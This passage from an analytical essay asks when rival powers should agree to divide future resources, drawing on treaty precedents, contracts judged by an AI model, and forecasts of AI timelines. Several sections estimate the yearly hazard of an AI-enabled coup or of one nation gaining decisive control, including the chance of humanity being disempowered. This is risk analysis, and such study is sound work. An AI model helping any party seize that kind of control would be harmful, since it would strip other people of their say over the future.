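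For individuals, the main difficulty is measuring the cap, because nobody knows what a tenth of a person's eventual claim will be. Someone who can't sell more than a tenth might still borrow against the rest. A cap also blocks good deals as well as bad ones, and the people who most want to trade, such as someone who would give up a large fortune for a secure income, lose the most.

Moorhouse considers two other restrictions. Society could require people to pass a test showing they understand what they are giving up, but people already disagree fiercely about how much understanding to require for organ donation, euthanasia and some kinds of elective surgery. Society could also let people make early deals about who owns resources but not about how the owners will use them. This would fix the shares but leave the moral questions about use open.

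### Fixed terms and renegotiation

A treaty with an end date lets the parties change the shares once they know more, and governments often choose such treaties. In a random sample of international agreements, more than 80% of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones had a finite term (Koremenos, 2016, *The Continent of International Law*).

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a short promise can be more reliable than a long one, because each party is more likely to want to keep it for its full term. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, did not want fixed shares. They could agree because the treaty would expire and they would renegotiate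 the quotas. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) presents a formal model of the same reasoning, in which states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains. The less certain they are at the start, the more they want a limited term and a chance to renegotiate. Few agreements would involve as much uncertainty as a division of galaxies. However, no coffee exporter could have taken over the whole trade between one agreement and the next, and Brazil still needed the other exporters when its share came up for review.

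Moorhouse imagines a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. The precedent is *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which provides for a review after 30 years. Moorhouse thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be.

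Under the Antarctic provision, the treaty continues unless its members change it, rather than ending on a set date. Once 30 years have passed, any of the governments entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings can call a review conference. A majority there can approve an amendment, but it takes effect only if all of those governments ratify it. If they have not done so within two years, any party can give notice that it is leaving, and it leaves two years later. A dissatisfied government therefore can't leave this way until about four years after the conference, which gives the others time to respond.

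The effect of a time-limited agreement depends heavily on what happens if negotiators fail to agree on a successor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits and no talks about a replacement (Woolf, 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). A division agreement that lapsed in this way would leave its parties with the no-deal gamble. An agreement that stayed in force until the parties replaced it would protect the weaker party, but it would also let whichever side preferred the old terms veto moral progress.

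### An interim agreement that the leader honoured

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, is a more encouraging case. The United States had a large technological lead in the early 1960s and could have built the system alone, but it chose to work with other countries, mainly for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The American share of the votes began at 60.1% and could not fall below 50.5%, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return for a quick agreement on favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later, which it expected to be less favourable.

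The interim agreements also limited what later negotiators could change. The permanent agreements had to keep the commitment to a single global system open to all states, protect the money that members had invested, and give every member a say in policy. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, with a transition period until 1979.

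So a leading power did once give up control on schedule. But it still needed foreign countries to build or allow ground stations, and what was at stake was a telephone and television network. A power with a decisive strategic advantage would need nobody's cooperation and would have far more to lose by keeping its promise. Intelsat seems to be better evidence about partners who will still need each other when the interim period ends. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends that a coalition of democratic countries run the first project to build AGI under an explicitly interim arrangement, partly because such a project could turn into a world government. Members of that coalition might resemble Intelsat's partners more than the United States and China would.

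### The race before renewal

Moorhouse points out that if one party has become much stronger by the time a fixed-term agreement expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the weaker party will lose most of the insurance it wanted. Both parties can foresee this, so they may race to be the stronger one when the agreement expires, and the agreement may collapse before then.

Climate negotiators have faced a similar problem. Beccherle and Tirole (2011), in *Regional initiatives and the cost of delaying binding climate change agreements*, study what happens when countries postpone binding limits to a later round of talks, as they did at Kyoto and Copenhagen. Without binding limits, countries pollute too much because each bears only part of the damage. The prospect of later talks leads them to pollute even more to strengthen their bargaining position.

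In *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012), countries can agree on emissions but not on how much to invest in clean technology. They invest too little when the agreement is short or about to expire, because a country that has already invested expects the others to ask it for deeper cuts. Harstad finds that short agreements should therefore set tighter limits, and that limits should be tighter near the end of an agreement. Rival AI powers would probably overinvest in military strength before a renewal, but the remedy could be similar. An agreement might restrict computing power or weapons most tightly in its final years, when the temptation to race is strongest.

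In the 1950s, several countries claimed parts of Antarctica and others rejected those claims. *The Antarctic Treaty* lets countries keep their claims, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support a new claim or strengthen an old one, so building more bases brings no legal advantage. A division agreement could include a similar rule that growth during its term will not increase anyone's share at renewal. This would work for claims that depend on law, but growth would still give more leverage to a state strong enough to ignore the law.

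A permanent minimum share would protect the weaker party better. Suppose the two powers with logarithmic values start at even odds, and one wins the race before the agreement comes up for renewal. If the winner can then take everything, each power values its position today as highly as a sure 1% of the total. If any later agreement must leave each side at least 20%, each values its position as highly as a sure 40%. The 60% not covered by the two minimums would stay open to new evidence and bargaining. An equal permanent division would give each power a sure 50%, so combining a fixed term with a minimum share loses a fifth of that protection.

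### Clauses that undo ill-judged deals

The parties could allow unwise deals to be cancelled later instead of limiting every deal in advance. Moorhouse proposes an impartial procedure for voiding a deal if at least one party seriously misjudged it, given what people could have known when they signed. Courts already release people from contracts signed by mistake, under duress, or on outrageously unfair terms, but these rules cover only extreme cases, and poor judgement alone is not enough.

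A society that grew much wiser during an intelligence explosion might adopt broader rules and apply them to older deals. The parties could also include a clause that cancels the deal if a particular future AI model concludes that it was badly conceived. Moorhouse considers this voluntary clause an easy improvement, but it would do little for reckless or confused people, who are the least likely to ask for it. Governments could make the clause compulsory, at least for deals that commit future income.

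Everyone who loses a bet has a reason to call it a mistake, so the judge would have to reconstruct what the parties knew and decide whether a better-informed person would have refused the deal before the result was known.

Wrongful cancellations greatly reduce the value of a deal meant as insurance. Suppose the two powers agree to an equal division when each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance that the winner later persuades the judge to void the agreement. Its value to each power falls from 5,000 units to about 3,400, or to about 2,300 if the chance is 20%. The winner would be the one asking for the cancellation and would also be best able to pressure the judge.

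A voiding clause therefore seems better suited to private deals than to treaties between great powers. A court can return a person's star certificates without changing the rest of society, but if a judge voids a treaty after one power has won, the loser gets nothing back. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting the judge change the shares within limits but never cancel the weaker side's minimum share.

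### Agreeing only on principles

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Forethought's summary, extends the idea of the voiding clause. If the parties trust future judges enough to let them cancel a bad deal, they might also trust those judges to work out the whole deal. The parties would sign only the general principles of exchange today and rely on wiser successors to interpret them fairly. For example, two powers could promise that each will benefit substantially from whatever resources become available, without specifying how many galaxies each will receive or what counts as a benefit.

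Such a deal would keep nearly all the value of later learning and avoid some of the problems of writing terms for a world nobody can yet describe. Constitutions often work in a similar way. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, explain that drafters postpone difficult questions either by using vague language or by explicitly leaving them to future legislators. The second method at least makes clear who has the power to decide, which would matter a great deal to rivals who each hope to interpret the terms themselves.

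An unclear rule can lead to a breakdown, as it did at the World Trade Organization. Its Appellate Body, established in 1995, was meant to be the final court for trade disputes. The rules let countries impose special tariffs in some circumstances but left those circumstances vague. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) describes how an early ruling against the United States became an informal precedent. As it continued to lose cases, the United States learned that the court's approach did not favour it. In 2019 it disabled the court, complaining of "judicial overreach".

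Bowen and colleagues model an agreement of this kind between two parties, either of which can leave at any time. The agreement's way of handling disputes favours one party, but neither knows which until rulings, which arrive at random, reveal it. When the parties are otherwise alike, each stays only while it expects to get at least as much as it would by leaving. For example, if the favoured party gets three times what it would get outside and the other gets nothing, each needs at least a one-in-three chance of being the favoured one. Once a ruling shows which party is favoured, the other leaves and the agreement ends, even though the two together would get 50% more by staying.

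In this model, slow rulings can be good for society, because an agreement that benefits outsiders lasts longer while nobody knows whom it favours. Vague terms can help for the same reason. In a division agreement, however, they only delay the dispute, since somebody must eventually decide who owns what. If the disappointed side can still leave then, signing the principles early has achieved little. If it can't, it has to trust an interpreter whose decisions it could not foresee.

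Evidence from national constitutions is mixed on whether brief, general terms last longer. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* reports that constitutions tend to last longer when they are fairly easy to amend and when courts can review laws, which supports leaving room for reinterpretation. However, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) lists level of detail, along with flexibility and inclusion, among the features that help constitutions last. Detailed terms that are easy to change may therefore be safer than a few broad principles. Countries also have legislatures and courts to fill gaps in their constitutions, while two rival powers would have to create such institutions.

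### Contracts that pay according to what reflection finds

The parties can also agree today on how each possible moral discovery will affect their shares. They then don't have to guess what they will discover, and nobody can refuse to trade after learning it.

Forethought's essay gives an example with two people, Ava and Ben. There is a 10% chance that a totalist theory is correct, on which the value of the future depends on the total wellbeing in it. If so, each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good as it otherwise would. Ava cares only about doing good. Ben has no strong moral view and values resources equally in either case. Each will have 50 units whichever theory is correct, so Ava's expected impact is

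0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545.

Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the totalist theory is correct, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is not. Ava will then have 100 units in the unlikely case and 44 in the likely one, and her expected impact rises to

0.1 × 100 × 100 + 0.9 × 44 = 1,039.6.

Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4 because he receives more in the likely case than the roughly 5.6 units that fair odds would give him. Ava and Ben agree about the probabilities, and neither needs to dislike risk. They gain because Ava has a much stronger preference than Ben about which case to be rich in.

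Ava's impact almost doubles, but it could not more than double with Ben as her only partner, because he has only 50 units to sell. The same limit applies to two powers of equal wealth. In a large market, Ava could do better by selling all 50 of her units in the likely case. At fair odds, each unit sold buys nine in the unlikely case, so she would have 500 units there and none in the likely case. Her expected impact would be 5,000, about 9.2 times what it was at the start.

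If the important case has probability q and makes resources m times as valuable, selling everything else at fair odds multiplies her expected impact by

m/(qm + 1 − q).

However large m becomes, this can't exceed 1/q, so Ava can increase her wealth at most tenfold in a case that has a 10% chance of happening. If the theory had an even chance of being correct, she could at most double it. These contracts are therefore most useful to people who care about unlikely possibilities and are a small part of the market.

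Diminishing returns reduce the gain further. If the good Ava could do rose with the square root of her resources, the original trade with Ben would increase her expected impact by 37% rather than 91%. She would then care more about keeping some resources for the likely case.

Other people who share Ava's values benefit from her trade without contributing to it, so each of them may trade less than would be best for the group. Moorhouse suggests they could agree to trade together, though larger groups are harder to organise and any member might hold out for better terms.

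### Who could judge the answer

Ava and Ben need a test that both accept before they know the result. Two mathematicians could make a similar deal about an unproven conjecture, which a proof would settle. Moral questions are rarely settled so clearly. If Ava and Ben had a wise friend in common, that friend might serve as judge, and they could cancel the deal if the friend never reached a firm conclusion.

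Moorhouse thinks an AI system could take the friend's place. The parties would choose a model from a developer they both trust, agree on the wording of the question and the date for asking it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The model could decide for either side or void the deal. It would have no personal ties to the parties, and they could check how it had answered many similar questions. If AI also made moral inquiry much faster, they might get an answer within a few years.

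The judge would not have to be perfect. Suppose its errors are equally common in both directions, and Ava and Ben know how common they are and trade at fair odds on its verdict:

| How often the judge is right | Ava's expected impact |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,040 |
| 90% | 980 |
| 75% | 863 |
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 545, the same as with no deal |

A judge that is right 90% of the time preserves almost nine tenths of the gain. Hidden bias is more dangerous than ordinary error. If Ben knew that the model was biased against totalism and Ava did not, he could get her to give up too much for units she would rarely receive. The model's answer might also depend on how the question is worded, so each side would try to word it in its own favour.

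These problems would be much worse for great powers. Each would distrust a model trained by the other. A company that built the judge would also have enormous influence over the result. If there are no objective moral facts, the contract could still produce a verdict, but the payments might depend mostly on how the developer trained the model.

Such a contract could still solve much of the timing problem. In the original two-view example, with credences of 60% and 40%, the parties could sign the 69/31 split today and agree that everything will go to the true view if a trusted judge identifies it. If the judge succeeds with probability 0.3 and never makes a mistake, the agreement is worth 0.80, as much as waiting would be worth if the window could never close. The parties would have to keep reflecting after they signed, and the losing side would have to obey the verdict even if it had become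 the stronger side. Without the clause about the judge, the agreement is worth 0.76 if supporters of a false view would voluntarily change how they use their share half the time, so the clause adds at most 0.04 in that case.

If the judge can be wrong, the best contract guarantees the losing view a small share even after the verdict. Suppose the judge still reaches a verdict with probability 0.3, but only three quarters of its verdicts are correct. Giving everything to the view it favours makes the agreement worth 0.73, barely more than the 0.72 from a plain division. Giving that view 90% and the other view 10% raises the figure to 0.74.

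## How large the hazard, the moral learning and the cost of delay may be

Guaranteed shares, end dates and outside judges make the choice between signing now and waiting less stark. The parties still have to estimate how soon one of them might win, how much they would learn before then, and how much they would lose by delaying. Cosmologists can calculate part of that loss fairly exactly. Most published figures for the first two quantities are judgements, and some are very rough.

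### When AI might produce a winner

The expiry hazard depends first on when AI will be strong enough to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about a system that could outdo a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

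Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a much more aggressive forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in November. They think AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

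Both groups have reason to distrust their own dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later they revised them sharply, because the speed-up that METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. The institute's panel also seems to have expected progress to be too slow. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

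Earlier surveys of AI researchers were no steadier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a similar one in 2023. Answers also change substantially with the wording of the question, and people who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part. For the next year or two, the November forecast probably deserves more weight than the spring panel's, since it uses evidence the panel did not have. But it relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

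### The chance that one party takes everything

Strong AI ends the chance to divide future resources only if somebody uses it to win control. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) asked forecasters whether a single decision-maker would end up in charge of the world. The combined estimate from 54 respondents was 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%. This is probably too high to use directly, because a world government that everyone had agreed to would also count.

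The winner seems more likely to be a state than a company. Forecasters on the same site put the chance at 6% when will_aldred (2024) asked, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* On a companion question, they also gave a 6% chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy.

A published probability over many years has to become a yearly rate before anyone can compare it with a break-even hazard. If the chance over T years is P and the risk is constant, the rate is

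L = −ln(1 − P)/T.

In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson of Forethought puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. The formula converts this to 0.35% a year, far below the break-even level of 3.8% for a decision-maker with a 3% chance a year of discovering the true view.

But Davidson expects most of the risk to come after AI has become extremely powerful and before societies have adapted, rather than at a constant rate. If the whole 10% fell within five years, the annual hazard rate in those years would be 2.1%. If it fell within two years, the rate would be 5.3%. The 10% estimate can therefore support waiting now and signing later, provided the parties can recognise the dangerous years before they begin.

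A coup is also an imperfect proxy for losing the chance to divide future resources. A country's new rulers might still need a deal with other countries after a coup, and a government could end that chance without a coup by winning the race openly.

An undated essay, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, estimates the relevant outcome more directly. Its author thinks the leading AI project has a two-thirds chance of trying to make one nation dominant, and that three quarters of such attempts would end with humanity destroyed or disempowered. That leaves a 17% chance that one nation dominates. The other outcomes are a lasting balance between several powers (25%) and catastrophe (58%). The author gives even odds that the contest will be over by the end of 2031. If those odds still held at the end of 2026, the contest would have about a 14% chance of ending each year. One nation would win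 in a sixth of those cases, so the hazard of one nation winning would be about 2.3% a year.

The next table lists these estimates with two rough combinations, which multiply a forecast of when strong AI will arrive by the 50% from Metaculus. Both combinations overstate the hazard because they assume that a winner would emerge as soon as the AI did.

| Estimate | Chance that one party wins | Hazard per year |
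|---|---|---|
| Davidson, spread evenly | 10% in 30 years | 0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's dates with Metaculus | 10% by the end of 2039 | 0.8% |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | 17% in the end, with half of the risk before 2032 | 2.3% |
| Lifland and colleagues' dates with Metaculus | 18% to 33% by the end of 2027 | 18% to 37% |

The highest rate is more than fifty times the lowest. Most of that difference comes from disagreement about when strong AI will arrive, since the second and fourth rows use the same chance that somebody wins once it arrives.

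The essay's 58% chance of catastrophe counts toward the hazard only as far as an agreement could prevent it. A catastrophe that would happen anyway is no reason to hurry, because it would ruin the division whether or not it had been signed. But on the essay's figures, humanity has a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe if the leading project tries to dominate, and a three-in-four chance if it aims for a balance. An agreement that changed the project's aim from dominance to balance would triple that chance, which matters much more than the exact shares. States could get most of that benefit by agreeing on how to build AI, and leave the division for later.

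Other forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity in some five-year period before 2100, even if progress is rapid up to 2030. The two figures measure different things, since people could lose control of the future without dying, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

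Foreign-policy experts disagree about how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report an April to June 2026 survey of 362 people, most of them in North America. Of these, 46% expected only two or three actors, 54% expected dozens, and few answered near the middle. Most respondents aged 35 to 49 expected two or three, but only 32% of those aged 65 and over did.

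Neither answer describes a single winner. Two or three leading actors might find it easier to negotiate than dozens would, so concentration could make a division more likely as long as more than one actor remained. But the chance to divide later is worth little if nobody manages to use it, and the experts were much gloomier about agreement itself. More than 80% expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, although they thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules.

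### Why a lead in months is not a hazard

The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to measure than any of these probabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of models whose weights anyone can download, counting from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

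The size of the gap depends on the test. On a different index, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models towards tests they can see.

These gaps are evidence about who would win, but the hazard is the chance that anyone wins this year. In Raschka's history of the gap, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The lag today is about the same size, yet few people would say that the danger of a takeover has stayed the same since 2024.

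The value of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it. If AI made research ten times faster, a 93-day lead would contain about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a lead would become decisive only if the intelligence explosion were large enough and other actors did not quickly check it.

Faster economic growth has a similar effect, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. Suppose two economies start at the same size and grow by 3% and 2% a year. The faster one would take about 236 years to become ten times as large as the other. At rates of 30% and 20%, it would take about 29 years.

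A leader can also lose its lead through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Theft would narrow the gap between the rivals, which would preserve the gains from an agreement, but fear of it might push the leader to use its advantage quickly.

Models are only one source of power, and the United States may have a much larger lead in reaching space. In the Forethought podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (November 2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the United States could then lock rivals out of space, and whether its launch lead could offset China pulling ahead in industry on Earth.

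Even a 99% share of launch capacity would not translate directly into a hazard, because rivals could jam or hack satellites, blind them with lasers from the ground, or attack launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build weapons in space that might threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents, but not to use them. If that is right, launch capacity affects a division mainly by giving the United States more leverage. A treaty dividing space resources would have to reflect that leverage, since the other side might have no way to collect its share.

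### How fast people learn about morality

The rate of moral learning is harder to estimate than the hazard. The two-view example mostly uses a 0.3 chance that reflection succeeds, or 3% a year, and both figures are invented. No one has measured the actual rate, and probably no one could, because that would require knowing which moral views are true.

Surveys can at least track opinion, as the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers did in 2009 and 2020. But we can't tell from the results whether philosophers were persuaded by better arguments or the profession hired younger members with different views. To compare this with the example, suppose a tenth of philosophers changed sides on some question over those eleven years. That would be about 1% a year, and it would count as learning only if they moved towards the truth. Similarly, attitudes to homosexuality changed within a generation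 in many countries, but we can't tell from the speed of the change how much of it was learning.

The length of moral disputes is better evidence. Utilitarians and their critics have argued for more than two hundred years without settling their dispute. If the chance of settling it had been 3% a year throughout, it would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting this long. The formula for learning about an unknown hazard also works for an unknown rate of discovery. Someone who began with an average estimate of 3% a year should have lowered it to about 0.4% after two centuries without an answer. At that rate, the decision-maker in the two-view example should wait only if the hazard is below about 0.5% a year.

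This is probably too pessimistic. A careful person can learn a lot from a dispute even if others continue it, and some moral questions, such as whether slavery is permissible, have been answered. More importantly, the record covers only people thinking without much help. AI could make moral inquiry far faster, and it could also make a takeover far more likely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 58% of the expert panel thought that AI would make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. The public was split, with 37% expecting improvement and 39% expecting decline. This is indirect evidence about moral learning, because the survey asked about difficult decisions rather than moral ones. The experts may also have been thinking of how AI helps people like themselves.

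Moral inquiry is also likely to lag behind other subjects for a technical reason. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, November 2026) describes AI models that keep improving as they spend more computing power on a problem, far beyond what they used on any one problem in training. Tillman expects this to work best where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in computer security or in mathematics, where mathematicians can check each line of a proof. Partial progress in ethics is hard to recognise, because philosophers may disagree about whether a new argument is a step forward at all. Tillman thinks the method will spread to new subjects as AI systems get better at judging quality, so the lag may not last, but even a few years could matter.

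AI could also distort moral reflection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on risks, the median expert predicted that reported cybercrime losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Many respondents named deception with fake media and personalised messages as a main cause. Systems that can persuade people to hand over their savings could presumably also persuade them to adopt moral views. The same experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. People in those countries would find it harder to debate morality openly, and their new rulers would be less likely to act on the public's conclusions.

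The value of a discovery is as uncertain as its likelihood. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that even if humanity survives, we should expect the future to achieve less than 10% of what it could. He thinks people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like.

In the two-view example, this could mean that the decision-maker is 90% sure that neither A nor B is true. The best division between them is then worth only 0.07, compared with 0.05 for having no agreement. If reflection still has a 0.3 chance of finding the true view, the break-even hazard for the whole period rises from 27% to 93%. She loses little if the window closes, because whichever view wins is probably wrong.

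That result depends on people acting on a discovery that would overturn everything they now want. If they would do so only one time in ten, the break-even hazard falls to 56%. If owners would be as open to argument as negotiators, MacAskill's pessimism is a reason to leave open how resources are used, but not how they are divided.

### What a year of delay costs

The expansion of space is speeding up, so galaxies are constantly passing beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the part of the universe people could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, or about three of its 20 billion galaxies.

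Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Waiting a year shortens that distance by one light year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of it, or one part in 5.5 billion.

Losses grow roughly in proportion to the delay. By Ord's figures, people who waited a million years before setting out would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies they could have reached. They would lose about 2% by waiting 100 million years, and 20% by waiting a billion.

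MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate half as many reachable galaxies as Ord does. Neither this difference nor the speed of the spacecraft affects the proportion, as long as that speed is at least 2% of the speed of light. The calculation assumes the standard model of cosmology. Ord cautions that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that the limits would be different if the universe's expansion were not accelerating.

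Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, and some writers have treated this as a reason to hurry. Ord thinks the proportion lost matters more. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy by more than one part in 5 billion.

People who disagree about when to divide the future can safely ignore the physical loss of galaxies. The lowest hazard in the earlier table, 0.35% a year, is about 17 million times as large as this rate of loss. Even if value fell in proportion to the galaxies lost, the loss would decide the two-view example only if there were no expiry hazard and the chance of discovering the true view were below about one in 2 billion a year.

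Impatience could matter much more. Suppose waiting to agree also postpones the use of the resources, and the decision-maker discounts later benefits by 1% a year. With a 3% yearly chance of discovery, the break-even hazard falls from 3.8% to about 0.5% a year. If she discounts by more than about 1.2%, she should sign at once even if the window can never close. Waiting to agree doesn't postpone use if the parties can start using the resources before dividing them, or if nobody could use them for a long time anyway, which seems clearly true of distant galaxies. But a long dispute over shares of the wealth that AI may create on Earth in the next few decades might delay benefits to people who are alive now.

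### Where the decision flips

The table below gives the value of waiting in the two-view example for different chances that reflection succeeds and different hazards. As before, reflection that fails teaches nothing, and the chance of success and the hazard both cover the whole period of reflection. Committing now is worth 0.72, so the decision-maker should wait wherever the value in the table is higher.

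| Chance that reflection succeeds | Hazard 2% | Hazard 10% | Hazard 25% | Hazard 50% | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.73, wait | 0.71, commit | 0.68, commit | 0.62, commit | 6% |
| 10% | 0.74, wait | 0.72, nearly a tie | 0.69, commit | 0.62, commit | 11% |
| 30% | 0.80, wait | 0.77, wait | 0.73, wait | 0.65, commit | 27% |
| 60% | 0.88, wait | 0.85, wait | 0.79, wait | 0.69, commit | 43% |
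| 100% | 0.99, wait | 0.95, wait | 0.88, wait | 0.75, wait | 56% |

If reflection takes ten years, Davidson's estimate, spread evenly, gives a total hazard of about 3%. Combining the Forecasting Research Institute's dates with the Metaculus figure gives 8%, and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives 21%. If reflection has a 30% chance of success, all three estimates favour waiting. If it has a 10% chance, only the 21% estimate favours committing. If it has a 5% chance, only Davidson's estimate favours waiting.

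The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues affects the analysis most. If strong AI has an even chance of producing a winner, the hazard could reach 18% to 33% before the end of 2027. Reflection at the pace of ordinary philosophy would achieve almost nothing in that time. On those assumptions, she should sign as soon as she can, if anyone could negotiate such an agreement within a year.

However, a person who accepts that forecast should probably also expect faster moral learning, because AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything might outperform them at moral philosophy too. If its arrival raised the hazard and the rate of discovery by the same factor, the best decision would not change, just as it would not change if a slowdown halved both rates. Whether strong AI arrives in 2027 or 2050 therefore matters less for when to divide resources than the range of hazards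 suggests.

When both rates are constant, the decision depends only on the probability that she discovers the true view before the window closes. The true view gets everything if she discovers it in time, and otherwise has an even chance of getting everything. Waiting is better than committing if this probability of discovery is above 44%. If people would act on the discovery only half the time, and otherwise settle for the 69/31 split, the probability must be above 61%.

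None of the forecasters above has estimated this probability. Tillman's argument suggests that AI will be good at weapons and computer security before it is good at ethics, because progress in those fields is easier to recognise. That would put the chance below 44%. However, besides having capable AI, a winner has to build or seize military power while its rivals try to stop it, and that could take years in which everyone, including the rivals, had access to very good advice. Two people who agree on every date in this section could still disagree about whether to sign now, because one expects useful moral advice from AI before anyone can win and the other expects it afterwards.
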